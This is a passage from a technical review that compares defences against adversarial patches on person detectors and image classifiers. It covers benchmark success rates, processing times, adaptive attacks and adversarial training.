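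Each of these teams found its own defence the best overall, which doesn't necessarily mean the tests were unfair. Developers know how to get good results from their own program and may run the others with default settings. Zheng and colleagues entered no defence of their own, which is a good reason to give their ranking more weight. However, they changed how some methods fill the mask and didn't test DisPatch.

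### Patches that create false objects

In the comparison on APRICOT's printed patches, each detector seems to have been tested only on the photographs of patches made for it, not on all 873 in the test set. The success rates that Ma and colleagues report for the three detectors fit groups of 299, 286 and 288 photographs, which add up to 873. If the photographs were split this way, SAC's increase in false objects on SSD, from 31.5% to 43.7%, is about 35 photographs, whereas applying the rates to all 873 would give more than 100.

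Faster R-CNN is the only detector that often reported the label the attacker wanted. Its success rates were:

| Defence | Targeted (%) | Photographs out of 299 | Untargeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 51 | 58.9 |
| DisPatch | 1.7 | 5 | 32.7 |
| Jedi | 3.0 | 9 | 41.5 |
| PAD | 3.7 | 11 | 39.8 |
| SAC | 3.7 | 11 | 43.1 |
| NutNet | 6.7 | 20 | 33.8 |

The first four defences are within six photographs of each other on targeted attacks, so their order means little. NutNet is the weakest against targeted attacks but nearly the best against untargeted ones. Which defence is better depends on whether any false object does harm or only a particular kind.

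Jing and colleagues reported a targeted attack success rate of 2.27% for PAD on APRICOT's small development set. That corresponds to 1 success in 44 or 3 in 132, while the 2.17% for SAC after training on APRICOT is 3 in 138. The difference between the two rates may therefore come only from the number of photographs counted. Neither figure covers untargeted success.

Like PAD and NutNet, NAPGuard and LGS stopped the benchmark's patch that detectors mistake for a person. Zheng and colleagues found that NAPGuard cut the AP for false people to 1.04 or less on all six detectors, and LGS cut it to 3.13 or less. They write that only Ad-YOLO did worse than no defence, but their table shows that other defences sometimes did too. On SSD, the score rose from 2.99 without a defence to 3.23 with Jedi, 7.01 with SAC, 12.01 with Zmask and 12.58 with DIFFender.

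The patch was made for YOLOv2 and hardly fooled SSD, so a defence could improve SSD's results only slightly. However, an image-cleaning defence made SSD report more people who weren't there. SSD may mistake a half-removed patch for a person more readily than a whole one, though the team didn't examine this.

### Printed patches in front of a camera

Ma and colleagues also ran three defences on their 600 frames of a person wearing a printed hiding patch. The attack's success rates, in per cent, were:

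| Defence | YOLOv3, indoors | YOLOv3, outdoor light | YOLOv3, outdoor shadow | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoor light | Faster R-CNN, outdoor shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 80 | 100 | 42 | 43 | 36 |
| NutNet | 24 | 23 | 27 | 9 | 13 | 3 |
| PAD | 39 | 40 | 21 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| DisPatch | 20 | 17 | 26 | 2 | 9 | 0 |

All three defences helped a great deal, but on YOLOv3 even DisPatch left the person hidden in about a fifth of the frames. The team's strict confidence threshold of 0.9 may explain some of these failures.

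If the 600 frames were spread evenly, each of the three conditions had 200, and the gap between DisPatch and NutNet indoors is 8 frames. Frames from the same film look alike, so one awkward turn of the body could produce a gap of that size. PAD's 19-point deficit against DisPatch is less likely to be due to chance. But all the frames show the same type of patch, so the test can't show how the defences would rank against other types.

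Zheng and colleagues photographed 540 frames of 30 patches, or 18 per patch. Three distances and five light levels already make 15 combinations, before any change of angle. The researchers found that defences which worked on pasted patches mostly worked on printed ones too. PAD was the exception, because it tended to black out people along with their patches.

The same fault could explain PAD's high failure rate on YOLOv3 in the other team's footage, since a blacked-out person also counts as hidden, but it's more likely that some of the patch survived or that YOLOv3's confidence stayed slightly below the threshold. PAD's mask doesn't depend on the detector, and Faster R-CNN missed the person in only 4% of the indoor frames that PAD had cleaned. If both detectors were tested on similar frames, PAD can't often have covered the whole person there.

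Jing and colleagues rated PAD more favourably after testing it on their 1,100 frames of printed patches. However, they compared it only with SAC and Jedi, neither of which was among the best defences in the benchmark. SAC's precision-recall curve coincided with that of the undefended detector. Their result is therefore compatible with PAD's poor performance against a wider range of defences.

None of these studies measured how long a person stays hidden, because APRICOT consists of still photographs and the other three scored frames separately. Suppose someone walks past a camera for 10 seconds at 30 frames per second, and the detector misses him in 60 of the 300 frames. The attack's success rate is 20% whether those misses are scattered or consecutive. Tracking software can bridge scattered misses, but 60 consecutive ones hide him for two seconds.

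The misses probably cluster in consecutive frames, at least to some extent. Zheng and colleagues found that defences did worst when the patch nearly faced the camera, and a person who faces the camera usually does so for many frames in a row.

### Time per image

The ranking changes again when speed is considered. In the benchmark, PAD was one of the three best defences but took about 30 seconds per image. Zheng and colleagues found SAC the fastest and NutNet among the fastest, so NutNet is much more practical than PAD at the same AP.

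Ma and colleagues found that PAD took more than a minute on a server with an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. DisPatch took 0.32 seconds on the same machine, 0.28 to redraw the image and 0.04 to find and replace the suspicious parts. These times do not include the detector's running time.

An hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 frames. DisPatch would need 9.6 hours to process them, and PAD, which takes 30 seconds per frame, would need more than five weeks. If an investigator samples one frame per second, DisPatch would process the resulting 3,600 frames in 19 minutes and PAD in 30 hours. Ma and colleagues accept that their program is too slow for driving and recommend it for recorded or nearly live footage.

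### PatchBlock on small computers

A camera on a robot or a lamp post has no data-centre processor to call on. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested PatchBlock on a laptop and on two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and cameras. PatchBlock uses only the main processor, so the graphics processor stays free for the victim model. The times per image, in seconds, were:

| Computer | PatchBlock, classification | ResNet-50 alone | PatchBlock, person detection |
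|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.074 | 0.018 | 0.326 |
| Jetson Orin | 0.204 | 0.061 | 0.782 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 0.318 | 0.072 | 1.384 |

Person detection takes over four times as long as classification on the laptop and the Nano, largely because its 416-pixel images have 3.4 times as many pixels as the 224-pixel classification images.

On the Orin Nano, PatchBlock processes less than one image per second, although the researchers describe its detection times as feasible for real-time use. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover almost 2 metres while it processed a single frame. This may be fast enough for counting visitors, but it is too slow for a robot that has to stop in front of someone.

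PatchBlock also takes longer than the classifier it protects, so the graphics processor would be idle most of the time. To reduce this idle time, the team prepares two to four images at once on the main processor. This raises the number of images per second only if the processor's cores can handle several images at once without slowing down, and it does not shorten the wait for any one image.

The weaker hardware did not reduce PatchBlock's benefit. On the Orin Nano, a toaster-type patch cut a vision transformer's accuracy from 83.95% to 0.05%, and PatchBlock restored it to 78.10%. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 78.55% to 3.05% and recovered to 66.0%. The detection scores are much less reliable. On the CASIA images, PatchBlock raised the score from 17.07% to 100%. These scores match 7 out of 41 and 41 out of 41, so this test may have been as small as the one on INRIA-Person.

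Energy use matters on battery-powered devices, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that PatchBlock uses 15.8 joules per batch of images, compared with 20.6 for their earlier method ODDR and 48.9 for Jedi. They measured power on the laptop, so the saving on a Jetson board may differ. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues included PatchBlock in their comparisons, and it has not yet been tested against NutNet, the obvious alternative for a fast defence, on the same patches and hardware.

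## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

Most defences protect much less against an attacker who knows how they work. Several of those that did well in the comparisons gave little or no benefit when tested against such an attacker. Others appeared to remain effective, but possibly only because the attacks used to test them were weak. Training the detector on attacked images gives protection that is easier to trust, and it can also make cleaning more effective.

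### Trading strength for stealth

Every method that finds patches relies on a signal, such as busy texture or a poor reconstruction. In most tests so far, the attackers ignored that signal. An adaptive attacker takes the defence into account and can accept a less effective patch to make the signal fainter.

Suppose a conspicuous patch hides a person 90% of the time and the defence stops 95% of such patches. The attack then works 4.5% of the time. A subtler patch may hide the person only 50% of the time, but if the defence stops 20% of these patches, the attack works 40% of the time.

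Naturalistic patches show the same trade, even though nobody designed them to defeat these defences. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the AP scores for people on Faster R-CNN, in per cent, were:

| Defence | Conspicuous patch | Naturalistic patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 71.3 |
| SAC | 59.7 | 73.2 |
| Jedi | 84.2 | 77.7 |
| NutNet | 85.2 | 75.0 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 90.1 |
| DisPatch | 93.2 | 90.6 |

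The conspicuous patch is 20 points stronger than the naturalistic patch when there is no defence, but the naturalistic patch does more damage against every defence except SAC. Testing NutNet with only the conspicuous patch would overstate its AP by 10 points, because the attacker could switch to another published attack.

### Are some signals too costly to suppress?

A smoother patch can get past LGS and still work. But Zheng and colleagues argue that suppressing the signal used by Jedi (high entropy) or Zmask (strong activations) also weakens the attack, because both signals are essential to an effective patch.

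The argument is more convincing for Zmask, because a patch has to disturb the model's internal values to change its output. An attacker can avoid high entropy more easily, since a patch in a few flat colours has little entropy.

Naturalistic patches only partly support the argument about entropy. They are weaker, as it predicts, but Jedi is also less effective against them. In tests by Ma and colleagues on Faster R-CNN, Jedi recovered 73% of the AP lost to the conspicuous patch but only 26% of the AP lost to the naturalistic one. On YOLOv3, the shares were 61% and 26%.

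Inconspicuous patches are an even harder test. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) describes patches that blend into a textured part of a photograph and mostly preserve its colours. When 28 people compared altered photographs with the originals, they picked out the altered one only 4.2% of the time.

The researchers made these patches in advance to get the classifier ResNet-50 to answer "toaster", without adapting them to any defence. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

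| Defence | Patch of Brown and colleagues | IAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Jedi | 46.8 | 78.6 |
| Hayes's saliency method | 1.4 | 89.8 |
| DiffPAD | 33.2 | 98.6 |
| Jujutsu | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| DIFFender | 35.5 | 99.8 |
| SAC | 2.7 | 100 |

Jedi did best against IAP, which gives the entropy argument some support, but nearly four in five attacks still succeeded. A patch hidden in busy texture need not have more entropy than the leaves or fabric it covers. Hayes's method and Jujutsu probably failed because both rely on the point with the greatest influence on the classifier, which lay outside the patch in about 70% of the images.

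These conditions favour the attacker, because each patch is made for one digital photograph and covers 14% of it. Dutta and Zhang report an average success rate of 70% for printed patches, but they tested the defences on digital ones. The comparison doesn't include Zmask, so it provides no evidence about activations.

*Segment and Complete* reports a milder form of the same weakness. Its defence, SAC, helped less as the researchers reduced how far a patch could change each pixel, although it still did better than no defence. The paper suggests training the segmenter on fainter patches.

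### SAC and Jedi under adaptive attack

In its designers' tests on COCO, SAC's AP fell only from 45.0% against ordinary patches to 44.0% against patches optimised to fool it. LGS's AP fell from 35.2% to 15.9% when the attack took it into account, barely better than the 14.4% without a defence.

Other teams found SAC much weaker. Zheng and colleagues, who show their adaptive results in a chart without giving the figures, report that an adaptive attack easily bypasses it. *PBCAT* gives scores for adaptive attacks on ten defences that leave the Faster R-CNN detector unchanged. Under a patch of the type designed by Thys and colleagues, AP was 37.3% without a defence, 57.1% with SAC and 64.4% with Jedi. (The researchers describe SAC as the best of the ten, but their table puts Jedi ahead.)

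The type of patch may explain the difference. The SAC paper used a new patch for each picture, placed at a random position, both to test the defence and to train its segmenter. The other test used a single pattern that has to work on every person, which may be unlike the patches in SAC's training data.

None of the ten defences worked against clothing covered with an adversarial pattern. *PBCAT* tested them on rendered three-dimensional figures wearing such clothes, and AP was 6% or lower with every defence. Even if a defence found the whole pattern, masking it would also hide most of the person.

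### DisPatch's own test

Ma and colleagues tested DisPatch with patches designed to change as little as possible when the diffusion model redraws them, which leaves DisPatch less to detect. They varied how much weight the attack gave to this aim. The AP scores on YOLOv3, in per cent, were:

| Weight on evasion | Conspicuous, no defence | Conspicuous, DisPatch | Naturalistic, no defence | Naturalistic, DisPatch |
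|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary attack) | 49.8 | 90.3 | 70.7 | 84.0 |
| 0.5 | 76.1 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
| 1 | 80.2 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 82.6 | 86.8 |

As the weight increased, DisPatch marked less of the patch, but by then the patch did little harm even without a defence. Ma and colleagues found that the two aims conflicted almost throughout the optimisation, which had not settled after 5,000 rounds. They conclude that DisPatch is robust to adaptive attacks.

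With DisPatch running, every adaptive patch in the table did slightly less damage than the ordinary patch of the same type. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary patch, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as well. The results show that this attack failed, but they give little evidence of how well DisPatch would resist the best one available. The table also has no weights between 0 and 0.5, where a patch might keep more of its strength.

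### Strong, or only hard to attack?

Attackers usually optimise a patch by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's output. A defence can disrupt this process with a yes-or-no threshold, a long chain of programs or a random step. The attack may then fail even though a patch that defeats the defence exists, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). An attacker can often overcome this by approximating the step that blocks the gradient, as SAC's designers did when they attacked their own thresholds.

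The warning applies to PAD and DIFFender, which held up better than most in the adaptive tests by Zheng and colleagues. They attribute PAD's result partly to the complexity of SAM, which makes it hard to optimise a patch against the defence, and DIFFender's to the randomness of its diffusion model. Both explanations concern how hard the attack is to run, and neither shows that an effective patch is impossible. A certified defence avoids this doubt because its proof covers every patch within set limits.

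DIFFender's performance also had less room to fall than most, since it came last of the nine defences in the benchmark's ordinary tests. IAP's patches had a 99.8% success rate against DIFFender without the attacker having to trace its gradients, which suggests that randomness is not much of an obstacle. That test used a classifier and the benchmark used person detectors, so the two results are compatible.

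PAD's robustness is still uncertain. PAD was not included in the IAP comparison, *PBCAT*'s tests of ten defences, or Zhang and colleagues' adaptive comparison on Faster R-CNN. Its heat map probably responds to varied texture, so a test with plainer patches would be more informative than another gradient-based attack.

### Training the detector to resist patches

Adversarial training changes the victim model instead of the image. A program attacks the model during training, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. The attacker can compute gradients through the finished model in the usual way, so a good test result is less likely to be due to blocked gradients.

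PBCAT, the training method in the paper of that name, puts a patch at a random position on about half of the objects in each training picture. It divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half that the detector is most sensitive to. It also adds faint noise to the whole picture, changing each colour value by at most 4 out of 255.

Training on patches alone did not help. AP under the conspicuous patch was 35.4%, compared with 37.3% for an ordinary detector. The faint noise raised it to 72.8%, and choosing the most sensitive squares raised it further to 77.6%. Under one clothing texture, AP rose from 1.6% to 24.9% and then to 63.3% (60.2% in the paper's main table). The training pictures contained no such clothing, so the detector had learned something more general than how to ignore small patches.

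These scores are for patterns optimised against the trained detector, so they already account for the kind of newly optimised patch that made the retrained infrared model fail again.

PBCAT helps some detectors much more than others. Under the conspicuous patch, it raised AP from 2.4% to 56.3% on the transformer-based DN-DETR, but only from 53.9% to 58.0% on FCOS. An earlier method that trains only on faint noise lowered AP on FCOS to 29.9%.

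### Combining training with cleaning

Zhang and colleagues placed several cleaning methods in front of a Faster R-CNN trained on faint noise alone, and ran adaptive attacks on each combination. The table compares their results with those for an ordinary Faster R-CNN, which come from *PBCAT* except for the score of ASD, Zhang and colleagues' own defence based on contrast at several scales. The two teams share several members and used similar tests. The AP scores, in per cent, were:

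| Cleaning method | Patch, ordinary detector | Patch, trained detector | Clothing, ordinary detector | Clothing, trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 55.5 | 0.2 | 29.1 |
| LGS | 24.1 | 63.3 | 3.9 | 44.6 |
| SAC | 57.1 | 55.5 | 0.3 | 26.1 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 72.0 | 2.3 | 28.6 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 82.1 | 2.2 | 27.6 |
| ASD | 58.8 | 88.0 | – | 70.1 |

NAPGuard alone added about 10 points under the patch, and training alone added 18, but together they added 45. This is probably because a patch needs a stronger pattern to fool a trained detector, which makes the patch easier to find. Zhang and colleagues found that patches made against the trained detector stood out from ordinary image content at all six scales they measured, not just the five finest.

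Training therefore makes stealth harder for the attacker, but not every cleaning method benefits. SAC did not improve the trained detector's results. On YOLOv8, the trained detector averaged 47.7% under two patch attacks and two clothing attacks. No earlier cleaning method raised that average, but ASD raised it to 57.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for combining ASD with training. If an attacker changes no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, the contrast $D_i$ that the change adds at scale $i$ satisfies

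$$D_i \le 2^i \varepsilon$$

They conclude that a pattern with too little contrast for ASD to find must be a small change, which the trained detector can resist. But the inequality proves only the converse, that small changes have low contrast. A plain grey square on a white shirt has no contrast inside it, yet it changes every pixel it covers by a large amount.

The experiments are better evidence for the combination. When the team limited patches to a narrow range of greys that ASD should miss, AP fell to 58.8% with the ordinary detector but stayed at 92.7% with the trained detector.

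Cleaning still adds little against some clothing. Against a camouflage pattern, ASD with the trained detector reached 54.6%, slightly less than PBCAT without cleaning (56.4%). Zhang and colleagues' comparison on Faster R-CNN doesn't include PBCAT, so it doesn't show whether ASD would improve a PBCAT-trained detector.

### The cost on clean images

PBCAT lowered AP only slightly on clean INRIA-Person images, from 96.2% to 95.4%, and raised it from 86.4% to 92.5% on the clean rendered scenes. But the people in INRIA-Person are easy to detect, and COCO is a harder test. When Zhang and colleagues combined ASD with training, the COCO score, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, fell by about 7%, from 0.374 to 0.349.

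A simpler form of adversarial training did much worse in *Segment and Complete*. The training lowered AP on clean COCO images from 49.0% to 40.2% and raised AP under attack only from 14.4% to 18.6%. If we weight clean and attacked images by how often they occur, as in the earlier comparison of defences, this training raises average AP only when more than two thirds of images contain a patch.

It was also slow, taking about 32 hours for each pass through COCO on ten graphics processors. PBCAT reuses calculations between training steps, which brings the computation it needs close to that of ordinary training. Both methods require the operator to replace the detector, as Ad-YOLO does.

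Adversarial training can seriously reduce some detectors' accuracy. YOLOv8 lost so much that Zhang and colleagues had to replace the main part of its network. Even then, its AP on clean INRIA-Person images was 66.3%, compared with 96.0% for the trained Faster R-CNN.
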